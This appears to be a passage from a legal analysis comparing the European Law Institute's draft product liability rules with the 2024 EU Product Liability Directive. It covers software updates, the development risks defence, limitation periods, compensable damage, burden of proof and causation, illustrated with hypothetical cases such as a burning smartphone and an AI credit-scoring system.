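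In the ELI Draft, an "authorised update" was one that came from the producer of the device or of its digital element, or had the consent of either. If the defect originated in such an update, the defence failed. If a third party supplied the faulty update without the producer's consent, the third party was liable as the producer of a separate digital product.

The 2024 Directive relies instead on "the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or update, modifies the product, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it is merely able to supply updates, itself or through a third party. While it has control, it cannot escape liability for defective software by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

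The two texts differ most over updates that the maker fails to provide. Suppose researchers find a security hole in the heating controller in 2031, and the maker does nothing. Under the Draft, the maker would lose the defence only if safety law required it to provide an update. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, now imposes such duties. Under the 2024 Directive, the maker loses the defence if the update was necessary to maintain safety and the maker was in a position to supply it. According to the preamble, the Directive itself creates no duty to issue updates, and the maker is not liable if the owner fails to install one.

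The Directive's test favours victims, but it is less certain. A company that shuts down its update servers might claim that it can no longer supply updates and so has no control. Courts would have reason to resist this argument, since accepting it would reward a manufacturer for abandoning its customers. The Draft would have avoided the argument, because a legal duty to update does not depend on whether the company keeps its servers running. But liability for missing updates would have ended when that duty ended.

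The manufacturer's control over a product also affects the standard of safety. Where that control continues after the sale, courts must consider when it ended. A controller from 2027 that still receives updates in 2033 may therefore have to meet the safety expectations of 2033.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

In Guiding Principle 9, Twigg-Flesner called for the defences as a whole to be revised. Several remain largely unchanged. For example, a maker is not liable for a defect that results from compliance with mandatory law, and a component's maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the larger product. Koch and colleagues also proposed a new defence for cases where data from an outside source caused the harm and nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter it out. Neither the Draft nor the 2024 Directive includes this defence.

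The most disputed defence concerns development risks. Under the 1985 Directive, a producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation was not enough to discover the defect. Member states could exclude this defence, and the lawmakers planned to decide after ten years whether to repeal it, but they never did.

Twigg-Flesner wrote in 2021 that if the development risks defence remained, lawmakers should reconsider its scope for digital products and AI and stop tying it to the moment of circulation. Koch and colleagues added that the law should specify what counts as available knowledge, now that so much information is online. Twigg-Flesner did not call for the defence to be abolished, but Monique Goyens of BEUC did, in the European Law Institute's newsletter. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, describes the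 defence as one of the pillars of product liability law, but questions whether makers of digital and AI products can still rely on it.

Although ELI doubted the defence's value, it kept the defence in the Draft and moved the reference date to the last authorised update. It did not define the relevant knowledge more closely, although it again called for this in its comments. The Draft also set uniform rules for member states, with no option to exclude the defence, so it would have imposed the defence on countries that had chosen to do without it.

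The 2024 Directive keeps the defence but makes it harder to use. The test is the "objective state" of knowledge, so a manufacturer cannot plead its own ignorance. The relevant period also includes the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control. Suppose the heating controller receives its last update in 2033, researchers discover a new method of attack in 2035, and someone uses it to start a fire in 2036. The maker could rely on the defence under the Draft, because nobody could have found the weakness in 2033, but the defence fails under the Directive if the maker could still supply updates in 2035.

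Whether an AI developer can use the defence depends largely on how a court describes the defect. The developer can plausibly argue that nobody could have predicted one particular harmful answer, but tests might well have revealed the system's tendency to give such answers. ELI's view that a dangerous capacity to learn is itself a defect points towards treating the tendency as the defect, in which case the defence would rarely help AI developers.

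Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence. They may introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and these must be proportionate and serve the public interest. A developer may therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in one member state but not in another.

### How long the maker remains liable

Like the 1985 Directive, the ELI Draft and the 2024 Directive give victims three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The three texts differ on the outer limit, after which a claim fails even if the victim could not have known about it earlier.

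Suppose a company sells the heating controller in January 2027 and last updates it in June 2033. The 2024 Directive applies to this device because it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date one day earlier. The table gives the latest date for starting a claim under each set of rules, as if each applied to the device.

| Rules | Property damage | Personal injury |
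|---|---|---|
| 1985 Directive | January 2037 | January 2037 |
| ELI Draft | June 2043, or later if safety law required another update after June 2033 that the maker failed to provide | No outer limit |
| 2024 Directive | January 2037 | January 2037, or January 2052 if the injury was slow to appear |

The Draft had a further exception for property damage. When a defect was inherent in machine learning or resulted from it, the ten-year limit applied only if the maker proved that the defect was not attributable to the product as sold or updated.

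Under the 2024 Directive, a "substantial modification" restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update such as a routine bug fix does not. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and if it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. If the 2033 update met this test, the limit for property damage would move to June 2043.

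This fits badly with the rules on control. If an error in the 2033 update causes a fire in 2038, the homeowner is too late to claim, although the Directive otherwise makes manufacturers liable for faulty updates. The later an update arrives, the less time there is to claim for the harm it causes. The Draft avoided this by counting the time limit from the last update. It accepted that makers would remain liable for longer, but pointed out that victims must still prove their case, which becomes harder with time. In 1985 lawmakers justified a fixed limit by arguing that products age and safety standards rise. That reasoning is less convincing for a product that its maker is still changing.

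For personal injury, ELI relied on *Howald Moor*, a 2014 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found an absolute ten-year limit too short for injuries that emerge slowly. Koch and colleagues also cited medicines whose side effects appeared only decades later. The Draft removed the outer limit for all injuries and mentioned thirty years as an alternative. The 2024 Directive allows twenty-five years only if a latent injury kept the victim from suing in time. Burns from the 2038 fire would be immediate injuries, so the longer period would not apply, and any claim would need another basis, such as negligence under national law.

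## Which harm is compensated, and who must prove what

Under the 1985 Directive, victims could recover only for death, personal injury, and damage to property they used mainly for private purposes. In Guiding Principle 7, Twigg-Flesner proposed reviewing this list with the aim of adding damage to digital elements and data. Koch agreed in the European Law Institute's newsletter, arguing that if data can be a product, the law must also compensate damage to data.

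In Article 6 of its Draft, the European Law Institute listed four kinds of harm: personal injury, including psychological harm; damage to tangible property; damage to files; and leakage of personal or other data. The 2024 Directive covers the first three more narrowly and leaves out leakage.

| Harm | 1985 Directive | ELI Draft | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Not mentioned | Covered if it is, or is likely to become, a recognised illness | Covered if medically recognised |
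| Property used only for work | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Property used privately and for work | Covered if private use predominates | Covered | Covered |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered if nobody uses the data for work |
| Leaked data | Not mentioned | Covered | Not covered |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Covered only after a breach of safety duties | Not covered |

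Under the Draft's wording on illness, someone whom a product had infected with HIV could have claimed before developing symptoms, but a sincere fear of magnetic waves would not have been enough without convincing scientific evidence of a risk. The 2024 Directive has no such wording, but the Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that an operation to replace a possibly faulty defibrillator can count as personal injury.

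The preamble, in the text the Council of the EU (2024) published before signature, requires psychological harm to be a medically certified condition that affects the victim's general state of health and could need treatment. A teenager with clinical depression could meet this test, but not one who is only unhappy because of a social network. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, had objected that the risk of psychological harm would be hard to price. In its 2026 Supplement, the European Law Institute reads the provision as a clarification that may even be narrower than some national concepts of injury. If so, the insurers' objection has little force in countries that already compensate such harm.

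### Property and data

ELI wanted to cover business property because the Court of Justice had ruled that the 1985 Directive was not simply a consumer protection law, and because producers can insure themselves. The legislator kept business property excluded and allows only natural persons to claim. In its Feedback, ELI accepted the political reasons for excluding business property but objected to limiting claims to natural persons. In some countries, families own their homes through a company for tax reasons. If a defective heater burns down such a house, nobody can claim for the building under the Directive, even though nobody used it for business.

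The rule on data is stricter than the rule on property. Suppose a self-employed photographer uses one laptop for both work and private life. She can claim for the laptop if a faulty charger destroys it. But if a faulty backup program erases her pictures, she can claim for the family photographs but not for those she also uses in her business. The Commission had proposed to exclude only data used *exclusively* for work. The legislator widened the exclusion to avoid too many lawsuits, so courts may now have to decide which files on a single hard drive were used for work.

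According to both ELI's comments and the Directive's preamble, a victim who can restore a lost file from a free backup has no loss to claim for the file itself, but one who has to pay a firm to recover it can claim the fee.

ELI described a data leak as the "flipside" of data loss and wanted the law to cover both. The directive's preamble leaves leaks to data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation lets victims claim compensation from organisations that control or process their data, but this does not help if a security flaw lets a thief copy private pictures from the victim's own phone and no organisation was handling them. The gap is fairly narrow, but it is odd in a law meant to deal with digital products, since the same flaw leads to liability if the thief deletes the pictures.

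ELI also failed to persuade the legislator on damage that a defective component does to the rest of a product. In its example, a car owner whose tyres damage the car can claim for the car from the tyre maker if she bought the tyres separately, but not if they came with the car. ELI called this absurd because to the owner the car and its tyres are different things in either case. It had more success with pain and suffering. The Commission's definition of damage mentioned only material losses, and ELI asked for an express statement that countries may compensate other losses. The final text *requires* such compensation wherever national law allows it.

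### The end of the 500-euro threshold

The 1985 Directive excluded property claims below 500 euros. Koch explained that some member states treated this threshold as a minimum and others as a deductible. The owner of a burnt sofa worth 700 euros would receive the full 700 euros under the first reading and 200 under the second. The threshold also ignored differences in price levels between member states. France had challenged it in court, and in Koch's view nobody had convincingly answered the French arguments.

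The threshold was meant to keep small claims out of the courts. ELI replied that people seldom sue over a few hundred euros anyway, even in countries with relatively low incomes. Business groups including EuroCommerce (2023), which represents retailers and wholesalers, still asked in October 2023 for a threshold to prevent "frivolous claims", but the 2024 Directive does not include one.

ELI's reply is convincing for a sofa but less so for software, because one bad update can cost each of 100,000 people 80 euros, and the Directive allows someone else to sue on behalf of many victims. The 2024 Directive also bars national law from limiting liability towards the victim, whereas the Draft would have let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, as the 1985 Directive did for personal injury.

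### Who has the evidence?

Guiding Principle 8, on the burden of proof, concerns the information gap between producer and victim. The producer has the source code, the test results and often the records the product sends back after sale, while the victim may have only a damaged device.

Monique Goyens of BEUC wanted to reverse the burden of proof entirely, as BEUC had proposed in 2020. Victims would only have to show that a product caused them damage, and the producer would then have to prove that the product was not defective. This seems fair where only the producer can examine how the product works. But many products that are not defective injure people, and under a full reversal anyone who cut a finger on a kitchen knife could make the manufacturer prove that the knife was safe.

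Under Article 9 of the European Law Institute (ELI) Draft, the victim would still have to prove a defect and causation, but member states would have to keep this from becoming too difficult. They could choose the method, such as a lower standard of proof or a right to information, because ELI did not want the EU to interfere unnecessarily in civil procedure. They would have to consider how likely it was that the product had contributed to the harm, whether the defendant was also responsible for the other possible causes, known defects in products of the same kind, and the defendant's better access to information.

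The burden of proving a defect or causation shifted to the defendant in two situations. The first was where the law required a product to keep logs so that people could later establish whether a risk had materialised, but the product had no logging function or the company refused the victim reasonable access to the logs. The second was where the product broke safety rules, including cybersecurity rules, that dealt with the kind of risk in question.

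### Disclosure and presumptions in the 2024 Directive

The European Parliament and Council also left the initial burden on the claimant but specified the methods of easing it themselves. Under Articles 9 and 10 of the 2024 Directive, a case can go through these steps:

1. The claimant sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and can order the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. A defendant who needs evidence from the claimant can ask for it too.
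2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It does the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
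4. If the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because the technology is complex, it is enough to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes whichever of the two the claimant has shown to be likely, or both.
5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This goes further than the Draft by giving every claimant in the EU the same tools. A member state could have met ELI's general requirement with much weaker rules. The presumption from an obvious malfunction is also new, though it only works if people agree on what a product should never do. It easily covers a lawnmower that drives into a swimming pool, but may not cover a chatbot that gives bad advice.

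The Directive is weaker than the Draft on logs. It has no special sanction for a manufacturer that ignores a duty to record data, and a court cannot order disclosure of records that never existed. The victim could argue that the missing log itself breaches a safety rule, but the manufacturer would answer that logs are meant to explain accidents, not prevent them. Under the Draft, the victim would not have needed this argument to shift the burden of proof.

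ELI approved of the disclosure rule but pointed out that people often need evidence before they sue, to find out whom to sue and whether they could win. It suggested extending the rule to the pre-trial stage. The legislator instead kept existing national rules on pre-trial disclosure, so access to evidence before suing still depends on the country.

### Is "excessive difficulties" too vague?

EuroCommerce and its co-signatories called the concept vague and predicted that claimants would systematically win "without strong evidence". *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, bases its economic objection on a rough Commission estimate that liability insurance premiums would rise by 25% on average. That figure covers the inclusion of software, the wider range of damage and the easier proof together, so it does not show what the presumptions alone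 would cost.

ELI supported the presumptions in substance but also found this one unclear. In its Feedback, it asked whether the difficulties must be excessive for the particular claimant or for anyone. It also noticed a contradiction in the Commission's wording. The claimant had to show only that a defect was "likely", which suggests a probability of 51%, but had to do so with "sufficiently relevant evidence", which courts in most countries would take to mean more than that. The final text omits the phrase about evidence but still does not explain for whom the difficulties must be excessive.

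The rule changes little in countries where civil courts already accept whatever is more likely than not, but a great deal where judges usually want to be almost certain.

Industry has a point about cases in which the claimant relies on likelihood to establish both the defect and the causal link. Suppose it is 51% likely that a program was defective and 51% likely that the defect, if there was one, caused the injury. The chance that a defect caused the injury is then only about 26%, but a court that considers the two questions separately might presume both. Courts can avoid this by assessing the combined likelihood that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The prediction that claimants will systematically win is still exaggerated, because they must first go through disclosure, and the defendant, who knows the product best, can rebut the presumption.

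### The burning phone

These rules can matter a great deal in a case like Koch's burning smartphone. Suppose the fire injures the owner, ruins a table and destroys too much of the phone for anyone to tell whether the battery, the firmware, an update or another company's app caused it.

Under the 1985 Directive, the owner must prove that the phone was defective but need not identify the defective part. A court may infer a defect from the fire, but that depends on national rules of evidence. The maker can reply that the app was to blame, or that the defect came from an update and so arose after the sale. In a country whose law does not treat downloaded software as a product, the owner has no strict liability claim against the app's developer either.

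Under the ELI Draft, the phone's maker would have been responsible for the battery, the firmware and the update, so the owner would not have needed to distinguish between them. National courts would have had to take this into account when deciding how much proof to require. If the law required the phone to log its temperature and the maker withheld the log, the maker would have had to disprove the defect or the causal link. The app's developer, as the producer of a digital product, would have been liable for a defective app.

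Under the 2024 Directive, the owner can ask the court to order disclosure of the maker's temperature and update records. She may not need them, because a phone that bursts into flames on a bedside table has obviously malfunctioned, so the court presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused her burns, since burns are typical of a defect that makes a phone overheat. The maker has to rebut these presumptions, and blaming the app may not be enough. It is foreseeable that people will install demanding apps, and the public can expect a phone to shut down before it catches fire. If a weak battery and a faulty app both contributed, the maker still owes the owner full compensation.

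If the maker proves that the phone was sound, the owner has to start again with a claim against the app's developer. This claim is harder because an app that uses too much processing power malfunctions less obviously than a phone that burns. She would probably have to rely on disclosure and the rule on excessive difficulties.

The phone itself raises the tyre problem again, with a strange result. The Draft would have let the owner claim the phone's value from the maker of a defective battery, but not from the phone's maker. Under the 2024 Directive she can claim it from neither, because the battery came with the phone. But if the cause was a defective app that she had installed herself, without the phone maker's involvement, she can claim the phone's value from the app's developer.

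### When a person acts on the output

The presumptions do not settle what counts as a cause in law. EU law lets national courts use their own tests for this, as long as product liability remains effective. Courts rarely find it enough that the damage would not have happened without the defect. They also ask, for instance, whether the damage was foreseeable or sufficiently direct. National law also decides what happens if a program and the device it runs on were both defective and nobody can tell which caused the harm. In its 2026 Supplement, the European Law Institute stresses that countries differ considerably on such cases.

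This matters most for software that harms people by influencing what they do. If a chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide, the immediate cause of the injury is the user's own act, and other factors, such as bullying at school, may have contributed. A court could find that the attempt is the kind of harm the defect typically causes and presume a causal link. It could also hold that the user's voluntary act breaks that link, and the Directive does not clearly prevent such a ruling.

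ELI cites a principle from a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller that would solve much of the problem. They argued that people's foreseeable reactions to software are part of how the software operates. So a doctor who trusts a diagnostic program too readily would not break the chain of causation, because the developer should have expected it. They excluded harm that comes only from content the software displays, such as advice in a video. The principle makes sense for programs meant to guide decisions, since their developers could otherwise escape liability whenever someone used the programs as intended. But it is not part of the Directive, and national courts do not have to follow it.

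Once a court accepts causation, the Directive does not let a developer reduce its liability to the victim because someone else, such as a patient's doctor, also made a mistake. The court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. For example, someone who ignored both a navigation app's warning and what they could see might receive less.

### Liability for breaking safety rules

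ELI's most ambitious proposal for filling the remaining gaps was Chapter III of the Draft, on liability for breaching product safety law. Liability required that the duty breached was specifically meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, that the breach increased the risk of that harm, and that the risk materialised. A duty to monitor products for dangers after sale would qualify, but a duty to print the manufacturer's address on the product would not, because it mainly helps the authorities.

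The victim had to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, with the same help as under the rest of the Draft. The business had to prove that it had complied. ELI reasoned that a victim would find it very hard to show that a business had failed to monitor its products, while the business should have records. The business could also escape liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway, or that an obstacle beyond its control had prevented compliance. These rules made liability under the chapter close to ordinary fault liability.

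Chapter III would have covered some cases that strict liability does not. A producer whose product was dangerous because it followed a mandatory rule had a defence under the strict liability rules, but would have been liable under Chapter III for failing to act once the danger became known. An online marketplace that ignored an official order to remove an unsafe product would have been liable even if it had never appeared to be the seller. The chapter would also have covered purely financial loss, such as the theft of virtual currency through a security gap, if the breached duty was meant to prevent that loss.

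The European Law Institute (ELI) called Chapter III the "missing link" for AI, because the proposed AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, contained no rules on liability. In its Feedback, ELI described an AI credit-scoring system that turns down unusually many creditworthy customers. Of the bank employees who should supervise it, 30% do not understand its limitations. According to ELI, if the producer fails to correct this as the AI Act requires, a customer who loses money because the bank refused a loan could claim compensation from the producer. But Chapter III applied only to defective products, and a defect is a lack of safety, so the customer would have had to persuade a court that poor supervision of a credit score makes the system unsafe.

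ELI objected that the Commission's alternative, the AI Liability Directive, was an extremely complex set of rules for AI alone, while victims of other equally opaque technologies would get no such help. It preferred one chapter covering all products. That is the better principle, but ELI recognised that claimants might use Chapter III to demand proof of compliance with irrelevant duties, either to see trade secrets or to force a settlement. It left national courts to stop them.

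The legislator left out Chapter III, and the Commission withdrew its own proposal. Victims can still sue for negligence under national law, and ELI suggests that a breach of the AI Act or the Digital Services Act could support such a claim. The Digital Services Act also has its own compensation provision. The customer who was wrongly refused a loan has no claim under the 2024 Directive, and some national laws rarely compensate purely financial loss outside contract.
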